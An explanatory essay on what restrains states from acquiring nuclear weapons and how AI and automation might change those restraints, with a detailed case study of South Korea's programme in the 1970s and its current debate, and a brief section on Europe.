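# What restrains states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and how automation changes it

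## Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that they held 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026 (Anadolu, 2026). Eight of the nine have tested a weapon. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* dates the first tests to 1945 for the United States, 1949 for the Soviet Union, 1952 for the United Kingdom, 1960 for France, 1964 for China, 1974 for India, 1998 for Pakistan and 2006 for North Korea. Israel has never acknowledged an arsenal, but most observers believe it has had one since the 1960s. South Africa built six weapons and then destroyed them, and is the only state to have given up an arsenal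 it built itself.

Many more states could have built a bomb. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and the scientists to do it in a crash programme. Specialists use the term nuclear latency for having the technology to build a bomb without having built one. Sagan later complained, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), that journalists, diplomats and scholars often exaggerate how many states could build a weapon quickly. Even so, the number with the means has been well above nine for decades.

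### What an arsenal requires

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. Engineers must then design a weapon that sets off the chain reaction before the material blows itself apart, and find an aircraft or missile to carry it. Finally, the government needs nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment it uses to keep its weapons safe and send orders to use them.

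Producing fissile material has usually been the hardest part of building a bomb. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who runs grant-making on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, calls it the limiting factor. The basic knowledge of how a bomb works did not stay secret for long, but enrichment and reprocessing require specialised plants, which outsiders can watch, and practical skill that some programmes never acquired. Other parts of the work can also cause problems. Sagan reports that South Africa's scientists designed their first device without consulting the military, and that it was too large for an aircraft to deliver.

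### Forecasts and the record

President John F. Kennedy made the best-known forecast of proliferation on 21 March 1963 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also raised the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world with as many as 25. There were six nuclear powers in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting India, which had conducted a test by then.

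Robichaud, citing a review of declassified documents by the former US official Peter Lavoy, traces the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually got it, but only China and Israel had it by that date. McNamara was rather good at identifying states with the means and some interest, but he was wrong to suppose that most of them would go through with it.

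Kennedy's forecast was also conditional, though people tend to omit the condition when they quote it. Asked about a nuclear test ban, he said he feared those numbers "unless we are successful". Governments that believed the warnings acted on them, so a forecast that failed was not always unreasonable. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) makes the same point about civil nuclear power, where fear that reactors would spread the bomb led to controls that helped prevent it.

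Still, most forecasts have predicted too much proliferation, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), which surveyed those made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War. After India's test in 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency listed ten further candidates. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired weapons since. At least one large error went the other way. In 1949, a few months before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, American analysts thought the most likely date for one was mid-1953. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) puts the average pace at one new nuclear power every seven years. None has appeared since North Korea's first test, twenty years ago.

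The fullest public dataset on the spread of nuclear weapons, Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), lists 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched a programme and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Fourteen states therefore explored the option without launching a programme, and seven launched one but did not acquire deliverable weapons. The count of ten excludes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance.

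Published counts differ even for this dataset. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which published Bleek's paper, gives 17 launched programmes in its summary, while the summary from the co-publisher, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives 16. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, use a broader test and count more than two dozen states whose nuclear programmes had a military component at some time. Acquisition dates are also open to dispute. Debs and Monteiro list Pakistan's as 1990 but treat Pakistan as a post-Cold War case because it did not test until 1998. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, object that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold under a different choice of dates. There have been only ten acquisitions, so moving one to a different era can change a result.

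### Why states want the bomb

Sagan set out three explanations, which he loosely called models. Under the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons because it faces a military threat, above all a nuclear one, that it cannot meet any other way. A strong state builds its own deterrent, while a weak one seeks a nuclear-armed ally. Proliferation then becomes a chain reaction. The Soviet Union built the bomb in response to the American one, China armed against both, India against China, and Pakistan against India. States hold back when the threat fades or an ally protects them from it.

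The domestic politics model explains nuclear programmes by the interests of groups inside the state. Nuclear scientists want budgets and prestige, parts of the armed forces want new missions, and politicians want votes. A coalition of these groups can push a programme through whether or not it serves the country, using a foreign threat as justification. In the norms model, states see the bomb as a symbol of being modern and important, much like a national airline. That meaning can change, and if the respected states abstain, abstaining becomes the norm. Sagan adds that such norms seldom spread without the backing of powerful states.

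India's 1974 nuclear test is hard to explain as a simple reaction to China. China tested in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and the security model implies that India would respond quickly. American intelligence thought India could test within a few years, but India started no crash programme. It also made no consistent effort to get a security guarantee from a nuclear power. Indian scientists and politicians argued over the bomb for a decade. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the test, she consulted a handful of advisers and scientists, and the defence minister reportedly learned of the decision ten days before the explosion. Her government was deeply unpopular at the time, and her support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan does not claim that this proves a domestic motive, and Gandhi never explained her reasons at the key meetings.

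In South Africa too, part of the threat said to have caused the nuclear programme came after the programme began. President F.W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the weapons were a response to Soviet expansion and the build-up of Cuban forces in Angola from 1975. But preliminary research began in 1971, and the prime minister approved the construction of explosive devices in 1974.

Sagan draws a general warning about method from such cases. Analysts assume that a threat explains a decision to build nuclear weapons, or that a fading threat explains restraint, and then search the history until they find one. Leaders' own accounts are little help, because leaders prefer to say they acted in the national interest.

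### Willingness and opportunity

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro think scholars gave up too soon on security as an explanation for nuclear proliferation. They point out that Sagan himself judged that the security model fit most cases best. They think the older version of the model was wrong to consider only the state that wants a bomb and leave out the adversaries and allies that would rather it did not get one.

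In their theory, a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing only if the security benefit of a bomb, *B*, exceeds the cost of the programme, *C*. Its opportunity depends on its adversaries, which can attack the programme before it yields a weapon. Attacking is rational for an adversary if a preventive war would do it less harm (*P*) than living with the new arsenal would (*L*). The state therefore needs both *B* > *C* and *P* > *L*.

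Conventional strength affects the two conditions in opposite ways. A strong state gains less from a bomb, which lowers *B*, but it is dangerous to attack, which raises *P*. The weak states that would gain the most are also the easiest to stop. Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state without allies gets the bomb only if it is badly threatened and strong, as the Soviet Union was in 1949. Iraq was threatened and weak, and its adversaries stopped it with air strikes, sanctions and finally an invasion.

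An ally's protection affects both a state's willingness to build a bomb and its chance of building one without being attacked. A reliable guarantee provides most of the security a bomb would add, so the state no longer wants one. But the same protection also deters attacks on the state's nuclear programme. If the guarantee is strong enough to deter an attack but the state can't rely on it forever, the state has both a reason to build a bomb and the protection to do so. Debs and Monteiro give the example of Pakistan in the 1980s, which had some American protection but doubted that it would last.

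Their theory also covers what an ally can do to prevent this. Threatening to withdraw protection works against a weak state, which would be exposed without it. Taiwan gave in to American pressure of this kind. A strong state could manage without its protector, so the protector has to offer more protection or accept that the state will acquire nuclear weapons.

Debs and Monteiro argue that no weak state without a powerful protector has ever acquired nuclear weapons, and that no state has done so without seeing itself as gravely threatened. The claim about weak states is easier to check, though North Korea is a difficult case for it. Debs and Monteiro class China as North Korea's unreliable ally, but they attribute the North's survival as a proliferator to the damage its conventional forces could do to South Korea, independently of China. The claim about threat is harder to check because, as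 Sagan warns, a determined analyst can find some threat perceived by nearly any state that built a bomb.

### The restraints and the treaty

A restraint here is anything that reduces a state's desire or ability to acquire nuclear weapons. We can use these two conditions to sort the factors that people credit with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low.

| Restraint | How it is meant to work | Acts mainly on |
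|---|---|---|
| Protection by an ally | A security guarantee meets the threat that a bomb would otherwise answer | Willingness |
| Pressure from an ally | The protector threatens to leave if the state builds a bomb | Both |
| Cost and technical difficulty | A programme takes money, years and rare skills, and export controls raise the price | Both |
| Treaties and norms | Neighbours abstain together, and abstaining becomes part of how a state sees itself | Willingness |
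| Detection | Inspectors or intelligence agencies find the work before it yields a weapon | Opportunity |
| Sanctions and attack | Other states make the attempt expensive or destroy it | Both |
| Burden of control | A government must guard an arsenal against accident, theft and misuse, and still be able to fire it | Willingness |

Maître (2026), in *Non-Proliferation in an "Age of Nuclear Weapons"*, lists similar restraints for the present and finds that several are weakening. Allies doubt American security guarantees more than they did. Support from China and Russia has made the sanctions on North Korea less effective. Political leaders in South Korea, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Germany and Ukraine have suggested, more or less openly, that nuclear weapons could make their country safer. Maître nonetheless thinks that the costs of building them remain high everywhere. Miller, who has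 reviewed the long history of predicted proliferation cascades, expects the risk to be real but manageable, and higher in the Middle East than in East Asia.

Much of this rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which was negotiated in the 1960s and took force in 1970. The five states that had tested before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civil nuclear technology. A member may leave on three months' notice if it judges that its supreme interests require it. Some 191 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1995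 the members agreed to extend the treaty permanently, and they review it about every five years, most recently in 2026.

Members without nuclear weapons also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, monitoring and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In the basic version, each state declares which materials and sites the inspectors should see, so it can hide others. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme under that system, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, stricter rules that give inspectors more information and faster access. It binds only the states that accept it, about 140 by Robichaud's count. The treaty itself also lets members enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes, so a member can come very close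 to a bomb without breaking any rule. A state that builds up latency in this way while putting off the decision whether to build a bomb is hedging.

How one explains the treaty's effect depends on which of Sagan's models one accepts. Under the security model, the treaty solves a problem of trust. Each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region but, failing that, would prefer that there were none, so it abstains as long as it can see its neighbours abstaining. The disarmament promise then matters very little. Under the domestic politics model, the treaty creates officials and pressure groups with an interest in keeping to it, and their opponents at home can use a broken disarmament promise as an argument against them. Under the norms model, the treaty changes what counts as respectable behaviour for a state. Debs and Monteiro are sceptical about this last effect because six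 of today's nine nuclear states built their weapons before the treaty took force, and it did not deter the other three. That is a fair objection to norms as a general theory of who gets the bomb, but it provides little evidence about the states that might have followed and did not.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Four restraints, each recorded only as present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and Bleek's dataset has only 17 programmes. Statistics can do little with about one case per combination, and the real restraints vary in degree. They also tend to occur together. South Korea has had an American guarantee, American pressure, a treaty commitment and an export economy that sanctions would hurt, all at the same time.

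A single factor can also both help and hinder proliferation. Civil nuclear power gives a state trained people and useful plants. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. A researcher may therefore find no overall link between reactors and bombs because two strong effects cancel out.

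The effect of alliances is the hardest to measure, because states with a nuclear protector differed from other states before the protection started. Many got their guarantee because they faced a dangerous enemy, which also gave them more reason than most to want a bomb. If they build weapons about as often as unprotected states, the guarantee may have restrained them a great deal. A protector may also send troops because an ally has begun to show interest in a weapon, which would make the troops look less effective than they are. But the superpowers often made protection conditional on abstaining, so the protected group includes states that were already prepared to abstain, which makes guarantees look more effective than they are. Debs and Monteiro note one statistical study in which American troop deployments had no effect on whether allies went nuclear. They contrast it with South Korea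 and Taiwan in the 1970s, where fear of an American withdrawal was a main reason for wanting the bomb.

Restraints that work well may leave little evidence. Debs and Monteiro argue that threats of attack or abandonment often work without anyone making them, because a government can foresee the reaction and never start a weapons programme. This is plausible, but it means that a lack of archival evidence fits both their theory and the view that no threat mattered. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, still found serious gaps in what researchers know about why states build nuclear weapons or refrain, along with doubts about whether the data on past programmes were complete. Records of what leaders knew and argued about at the time are better evidence than a coincidence of dates, but for most countries those records are partial.

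### Four things that automation can mean

Discussions of artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons often conflate developments that affect different restraints. One is AI that helps to build a weapon or hide the work, which could lower the cost of a programme (*C* above) and shorten the time an adversary has to attack. Debs and Monteiro observe that no state facing a credible threat of attack has ever kept its programme secret until the bomb was finished, and they think surveillance and inspection make it very unlikely that any will. AI that was good at concealment would put that judgement in doubt.

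AI can also hinder proliferation by helping to detect secret programmes. Software that searches satellite images, trade records or inspection data for signs of secret work would give other states earlier warning, and so more time to impose sanctions or attack. Because the same advance in AI may help both states that hide a programme and those trying to find it, its net effect on proliferation cannot be inferred from the capability alone.

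Automated launch concerns states that already have nuclear weapons. Once switched on, a machine carries out some or all of the steps to a nuclear launch without a further human decision. A simple set of sensors and timers could do this without AI. Software that only advises leaders is not automated launch, but it has its own dangers. Anadolu describes a 2025 SIPRI study that warned of automation bias in a crisis, the tendency of officials to accept a system's output without checking it properly.

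Delegation means giving subordinates the authority or the physical ability to use nuclear weapons. Specialists call this pre-delegation when a government does it before a crisis. A government can delegate without using any machine, by letting an officer fire without further orders.

Governments consider both automated launch and delegation because they need a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Owning some warheads does not guarantee this ability. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued this in 1958, when it was commonly believed that two nuclear arsenals balance each other automatically. Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* builds on his essay to examine newer nuclear powers. An enemy might destroy the weapons in a counterforce attack. It might instead attempt a decapitation strike, which kills the leaders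 or cuts them off from their forces, so that the weapons survive but nobody can order their use.

States usually respond to the threat of counterforce strikes with more warheads, mobile missiles and submarines. To guard against decapitation, a government can let commanders fire once they have lost contact with the capital, or it can build a machine that passes on the launch order in the leaders' place. Either can substitute for the other, and some arrangements combine them. A ruler who fears a coup, or who doubts that officers would obey, has a reason to prefer the machine, while one who is more afraid of a false alarm may prefer an officer who can look at the evidence and hesitate.

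Automated launch and the delegation of launch authority to field commanders both affect proliferation by changing the value of a small arsenal. If a cheap launch arrangement lets a new nuclear state threaten retaliation even after losing its leaders, a bomb is worth more to it and *B* rises. If the same arrangement makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, the arsenal becomes harder and more costly to control. Because a state can substitute delegation for automation, one that has no automated system may still have handed launch authority to its field commanders, which limits what outsiders can infer. A ban on automated launch that doesn't also limit delegation could lead a frightened government to delegate.

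## South Korea: protection by an ally

South Korea had one of the strongest security guarantees in the world when its government began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. The United States had fought on its side in the Korean War of 1950–53 and then signed a defence treaty with it. In the 1960s the United States kept more than fifty thousand troops there, along with tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range arms meant for use near a battlefield. American protection did not prevent the attempt, but South Korea's dependence on it gave Washington the means to stop the programme, and Seoul dropped its plan in 1976 without having built a bomb.

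### Park's programme and how it ended

By 1970 President Park Chung-hee, a general who had taken power in a 1961 coup, had reason to doubt American protection. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill him at his residence. Afterward, an American envoy refused to promise that the United States would retaliate automatically for another raid. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. Park objected strongly. He had sent soldiers to fight in Vietnam, and his government had believed this would keep American troops in South Korea.

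Work on a weapon design began in late 1972 under Project 890. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified American records, cites the scholar Se Young Jang, who identified the troop withdrawal as a major catalyst for Park's decision. The evidence for Park's motive is mostly indirect. Researchers have interviewed former officials, but South Korean records of the decision may not exist, and it is unclear what happened to Park's papers after his assassination in 1979. Park told the *Washington Post* in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. Because he was speaking to an American newspaper, he may have been trying to pressure Washington as much as explain himself.

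South Korea had no plant for making fissile material, so its officials negotiated with a French company to buy a reprocessing plant. They also negotiated with Canada for reactors whose spent fuel was easier to divert than that of the common American type. These attempts to buy equipment revealed the programme. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported only a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted nuclear weapons, but by the end of the year it had evidence that the first phase of a programme had started. American analysts at first thought South Korea could have a bomb by 1980. In January 1975 they revised that estimate to within ten years.

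Washington lobbied South Korea's nuclear suppliers as well as Seoul. Canada, embarrassed that India had used a Canadian reactor for its 1974 test, made membership of the NPT a condition of its reactor sale, and South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975. A French official told the Americans that France would accept cancellation of the reprocessing plant if the French company was reimbursed for its termination costs. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* set out the terms of a first direct approach to the South Koreans. The embassy would ask them not to proceed with the plant and warn that it could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, in particular a pending loan for Kori-2, their second American-built power reactor. In return, they could take part in a shared reprocessing plant for East Asia if one was built.

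Seoul at first refused. In September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told Ambassador Richard Sneider that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. A month later the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that if it ran continuously for a year, it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the kind dropped on Nagasaki. According to Burr, the ambassador called this "devastating" and admitted that Seoul might have to cancel. American officials also proposed to warn Seoul that they would withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2. According to South Korean foreign ministry papers, the plan ended in early 1976 because of American opposition. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reported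 on the papers when they became public.

It is less clear whether Washington threatened to end the alliance. Some former officials have said in interviews that it did, but historians have found no document in which an American official makes that threat outright. The best contemporary evidence is a note by the British ambassador in Seoul. According to the note, Sneider had orders to warn Park that the United States would cut off economic assistance and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea if he went ahead. The Ford administration was also reassuring South Korea. Ford had told Park in November 1974 that the troops would stay, and his advisers blocked Pentagon proposals for further changes.

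South Korea remained interested in a bomb after the plant was cancelled. When President Jimmy Carter ordered American ground forces to withdraw in 1977, Park's government was already expanding its research on nuclear fuel, and its foreign minister hinted that the country might decide for itself about nuclear weapons. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but South Korean scientists still did plutonium research in the early 1980s that broke the country's safeguards agreement.

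### Reassurance and coercion

An ally can restrain a state by meeting its need for security, which is called reassurance, or by threatening to withdraw protection, which is called coercion.

Park's programme seems to have begun because reassurance failed, since serious work followed the decision to cut troops. Coercion seems to have ended it, but the best-documented pressure concerned loans and technology rather than protection. South Korea was industrialising quickly, imported more than half its energy and needed American reactors and credit. Washington could therefore hurt the nuclear programme without weakening the defence of an ally it wanted to keep. It would have had less leverage over a state with its own nuclear industry.

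The clearest evidence that threatening to abandon an ally can restrain it comes from West Germany. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studied the country's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that a guarantee of protection may not be enough without a threat to withdraw it. A state in danger cannot be sure that its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it has a reason to want its own weapons even while protection is strong. The protector must therefore threaten to leave, but also promise to stay if the ally complies, because an ally that expects to be abandoned either way has no reason to give in. As in Debs and Monteiro's theory, the threat works only on an ally that could not manage without its protector.

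West Germany's case suggests that reassurance from an ally is not always sufficient. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, a review of Gerzhoy's work, points out that West German leaders were interested in a bomb even though they had a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops and physical access to American nuclear weapons. They backed away only after both American threats and assurances, and became interested again when the Johnson administration abandoned the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO members to control some nuclear weapons jointly.

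Gerzhoy also finds that 12 of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons, so a guarantee often did not end a state's interest in them. Guarantees may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many of the 27 would have done so without a guarantee.

Miller raises a problem for the coercion argument. Allies that depend so heavily on their protector should expect the threat and never start a programme. Miller argues that West Germany did not expect it because the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s. This might also explain why Park took the risk, though he may have hoped to keep the work secret. A South Korean government today, by contrast, knows how Washington reacted to Park's programme.

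### The statistical evidence

Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) combines a statistical comparison of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concludes that security guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* examines three forms of protection separately, with more mixed results. It finds strong evidence that an ally's deployment of nuclear weapons on a state's territory reduces that state's motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do.

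South Korea in the 1970s does not fit Reiter's results well, because Park started his programme when American troops were leaving but the number of American nuclear weapons in the country stayed about the same. One case cannot overturn an average across many countries, but this one suggests that a government may judge its protector's intentions by whatever is changing, which in 1970 was the number of American soldiers.

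The main weakness of all such comparisons is that protectors do not give guarantees at random. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that the prospect of proliferation can lead a great power to strengthen its commitment. The Ford administration, for example, kept American troops in Korea as part of its effort to stop Park's nuclear programme.

Surveys avoid part of this problem because the same people can answer questions about different situations. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*, a survey of South Korean officials and experts, found that 51 per cent of those who opposed a bomb would support one if American protection failed, for example through a withdrawal of ground troops. This is good evidence that the guarantee matters to the people who would advise on the decision, but weaker evidence of what they would do, since people cannot easily predict how they would act in a crisis.

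### The South Korean debate since 2023

In 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol remarked publicly on South Korea's capacity to build nuclear weapons. Conservatives had campaigned on the issue for more than a decade, but CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* identifies this as the point when the debate reached the presidency. That April, Yoon and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss planning and reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT. The exchange resembled the one Ford had offered Park, except that South Korea now had no weapons programme to cancel.

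The declaration seems to have affected public opinion only briefly. The East Asia Institute, a research institute in Seoul, asks every year whether people support a South Korean bomb "if the North Korean nuclear threat persists". According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026), support fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent in 2023, after the declaration, then rose to 71.4 per cent in 2024 as North Korea and Russia grew closer. It was 69.1 per cent in July 2026. The Asan Institute, another South Korean research institute, found almost a year after the declaration that public confidence in American nuclear assurances had fallen. The declaration may therefore have had less to do with the 2023 fall in support than it appears.

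Question wording affects poll results, though not always the level of support. In August 2026 Gallup Korea asked whether the country should have its own nuclear weapons, with no condition about North Korea, and found 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against (The Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). Support was four points lower than in the East Asia Institute's July poll, but opposition was ten points higher. People seem less likely to oppose nuclear weapons when the question reminds them of the North Korean threat. The Asan Institute recorded 76.2 per cent support in 2025, nearly nine points more than the East Asia Institute found that year.

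These questions also leave out the possible consequences of acquiring nuclear weapons. When researchers spelled out the economic damage from sanctions or the deaths that a preventive strike could cause, South Korean support fell by around 20 to 25 percentage points. A government deciding whether to build a bomb would have to consider both, so the usual polls probably overstate how many people would support building one in practice. Gallup also found that, of the 55 per cent who did not think North Korea might really start a war, 58 per cent still wanted South Korea to have nuclear weapons, which suggests that better protection against an attack might not change their minds.

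Despite the polls, South Korea still has a strict non-nuclear policy, as 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) describes it, and relies on the American guarantee. President Lee Jae Myung, who succeeded Yoon in 2025, has sought nuclear technology that stops short of a weapon. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Washington endorsed his plan for conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. It also supported a process that would lead to civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to launch nuclear sub working groups* (2026). Fifty years earlier, the United States had worked hard to keep a small reprocessing plant out of the country.

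The submarines themselves would not give South Korea a bomb, as the design under consideration uses uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, well below the usual level for weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing on South Korean soil are a larger proliferation concern, because they would add to the country's latency and make hedging easier. The submarines also pose a safeguards problem, because inspectors cannot follow fuel inside a military submarine as they would in a power station. In September 2026 Seoul notified the IAEA that it wanted to discuss an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material in military uses other than weapons.

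South Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project has moved slowly. The country's defence acquisition agency approved the basic strategy in early November 2026, under which the project would start in 2027 and the first submarine would enter service in the late 2030s. But there is no deal on fuel, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project* reports that a second round of talks due in July never took place. Seoul hopes for a separate military agreement like the one that lets Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The Democrats, who have just won both chambers of the US Congress, include many advocates of non-proliferation. The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026) quotes a former vice defence minister who expects that the Democrats could add constraints.

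The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 called for a more limited American role in deterring North Korea, which gives Seoul more reason to worry about abandonment. At the same time, some people in Washington have begun to ask whether it would be so bad for an ally to have the bomb. Dalton (2026) describes the same argument in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw. If an American government came to accept it, American coercion to keep Seoul from building a bomb would disappear, along with much of the reassurance. In a survey of Americans by the Korea Economic Institute, reported in The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026), 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb, though 58 per cent supported the submarines.

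### Europe in 2026

European states have similar doubts about American protection, but a nuclear-armed neighbour, France, is offering to help. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states (Perry World House, 2026). Estonia and Latvia had already said they were open to a French deterrent. In *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally*, Rao (2026) reports that Poland's president called in February for the country to pursue independent capabilities against Russia.

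A French guarantee would address the same motive as the American one and raise the same doubt about whether France would risk its own cities to defend Tallinn. Still, a state with two protectors is less exposed if one leaves. It might also be harder to coerce, unless both protectors made the same threat. South Korea has no second protector available, which is one reason a loss of confidence in Washington leads more directly to talk of a national bomb there. Poland's president has gone further in public than the South Korean government, but his call is far from being a weapons programme, and Poland has far less nuclear industry to build one from.

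### How automation could change an ally's protection

Much of the doubt about an American guarantee comes from the harm the United States might suffer by honouring it. North Korea has built intercontinental missiles to threaten American cities so that the United States will hesitate to intervene. If AI helped American forces find and destroy those missiles, or helped missile defences intercept them, defending Seoul would be less risky and the guarantee would be easier to believe.

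Some evidence suggests that the protector's risk matters, though none of it involves AI. Kim and Huffmon (2025) ran two survey experiments with voters in South Carolina. In the first, higher costs of protecting South Korea increased support for a South Korean bomb, but not for an immediate end to American protection. In the second, support for a South Korean bomb rose when respondents learned of direct threats to American security. Lower risks would plausibly have the opposite effect, but the experiments tested only an increase, and voters in one state do not set nuclear policy.

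The technical part of the argument is more speculative. Panda (2021), in *Knocking Nuclear Weapons Off Their Pedestal*, noted that the American system for intercepting intercontinental missiles had a poor test record, and expected gradual improvement rather than a breakthrough. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, and that their pace matters more than that of AI. It is also uncertain whether a small arsenal like North Korea's could survive an AI-aided attack. Even a system that worked might do little to reassure Seoul. South Koreans can see an American submarine in port, but software for finding hidden launchers has to stay secret so that the other side doesn't learn how to defeat it.

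Automation could also make protection less welcome. A protected state may worry that its ally will fight too readily, as well as that it will not fight at all. *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (Sukin 2020) draws on South Korean opinion to argue that a very credible guarantee can make some people fear that the ally will miscalculate, and so increase their support for a national bomb. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, also by Sukin, tested the idea on 1,233 people in the United Kingdom in 2021. Respondents read about a Russian attack on a NATO member, in versions that varied the credibility of the American guarantee. Credible guarantees raised fears of an American-driven war and increased support for investment in British nuclear forces. Respondents showed little sign of treating the guarantee as a substitute for those forces.

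There is also historical evidence of this fear inside a government. In the 1950s, when Britain was debating whether to build a thermonuclear bomb, the minister Lord Salisbury worried that without one the country could not restrain impatient people in Washington from starting a world war. Britain already had atomic weapons, so this is better evidence about why a state enlarges an arsenal than about why it acquires a first one. The same limit applies to the 2021 experiment.

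Nobody appears to have tested whether automation makes the fear worse. In theory, machines would shorten the time between a warning and a response, leaving the protector even less time to consult its ally. Sukin points out that the need for quick decisions already makes it hard for allies to get a say over nuclear use. An ally with this worry might ask for shared control or a veto instead of building a bomb. But the worry would be hardest to remove where automation did most to reduce the danger to the protector. A system that could destroy North Korean launchers within minutes would make American cities safer, but it would also give Seoul, which is close to the border, a new reason to fear a war that began with a false alarm.

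Precise conventional missiles and autonomous weapons could partly substitute for nuclear weapons. South Korea already plans to use conventional missiles against North Korean launchers and leaders. The 38 North article proposes extending this plan with a "kill web" that links satellites, drone swarms and AI software that recognises mobile launchers, so that almost no time passes between detection and attack. If Seoul could destroy most of the weapons that threaten it, it would have less need to threaten nuclear retaliation.

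The record gives limited support to the argument that conventional missiles can substitute for nuclear weapons. South Korea has built up its missile forces without building a bomb, but the American guarantee and the NPT were in place throughout, so the missiles may not be the reason. Nor have the missiles made the public lose interest in nuclear weapons. Conventional weapons are a poor replacement for the threat to destroy a city. Panda notes that matching even the earliest nuclear bombs would take an impractical amount of ordinary explosive. Precision can make up for some of this when the target is a launcher or a bunker in a known place, but not when the purpose is to threaten damage so great that nobody would risk it.

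Better conventional forces may even help a state develop nuclear weapons. Park wanted long-range missiles and nuclear weapons at the same time, and a ballistic missile that can carry a heavy conventional warhead may be able to carry a nuclear one. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) warns that when the United States strengthens its allies' conventional forces, it may also improve their ability to build or deliver nuclear weapons. Small drones raise this concern much less, because they could not lift a nuclear warhead. But any weapon that lets South Korea defend itself also makes it less dependent on American troops. Seoul would then have less need of a bomb, but Washington would also have less power to stop it from building one.

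## Sweden and the treaty: the norm against acquiring the bomb

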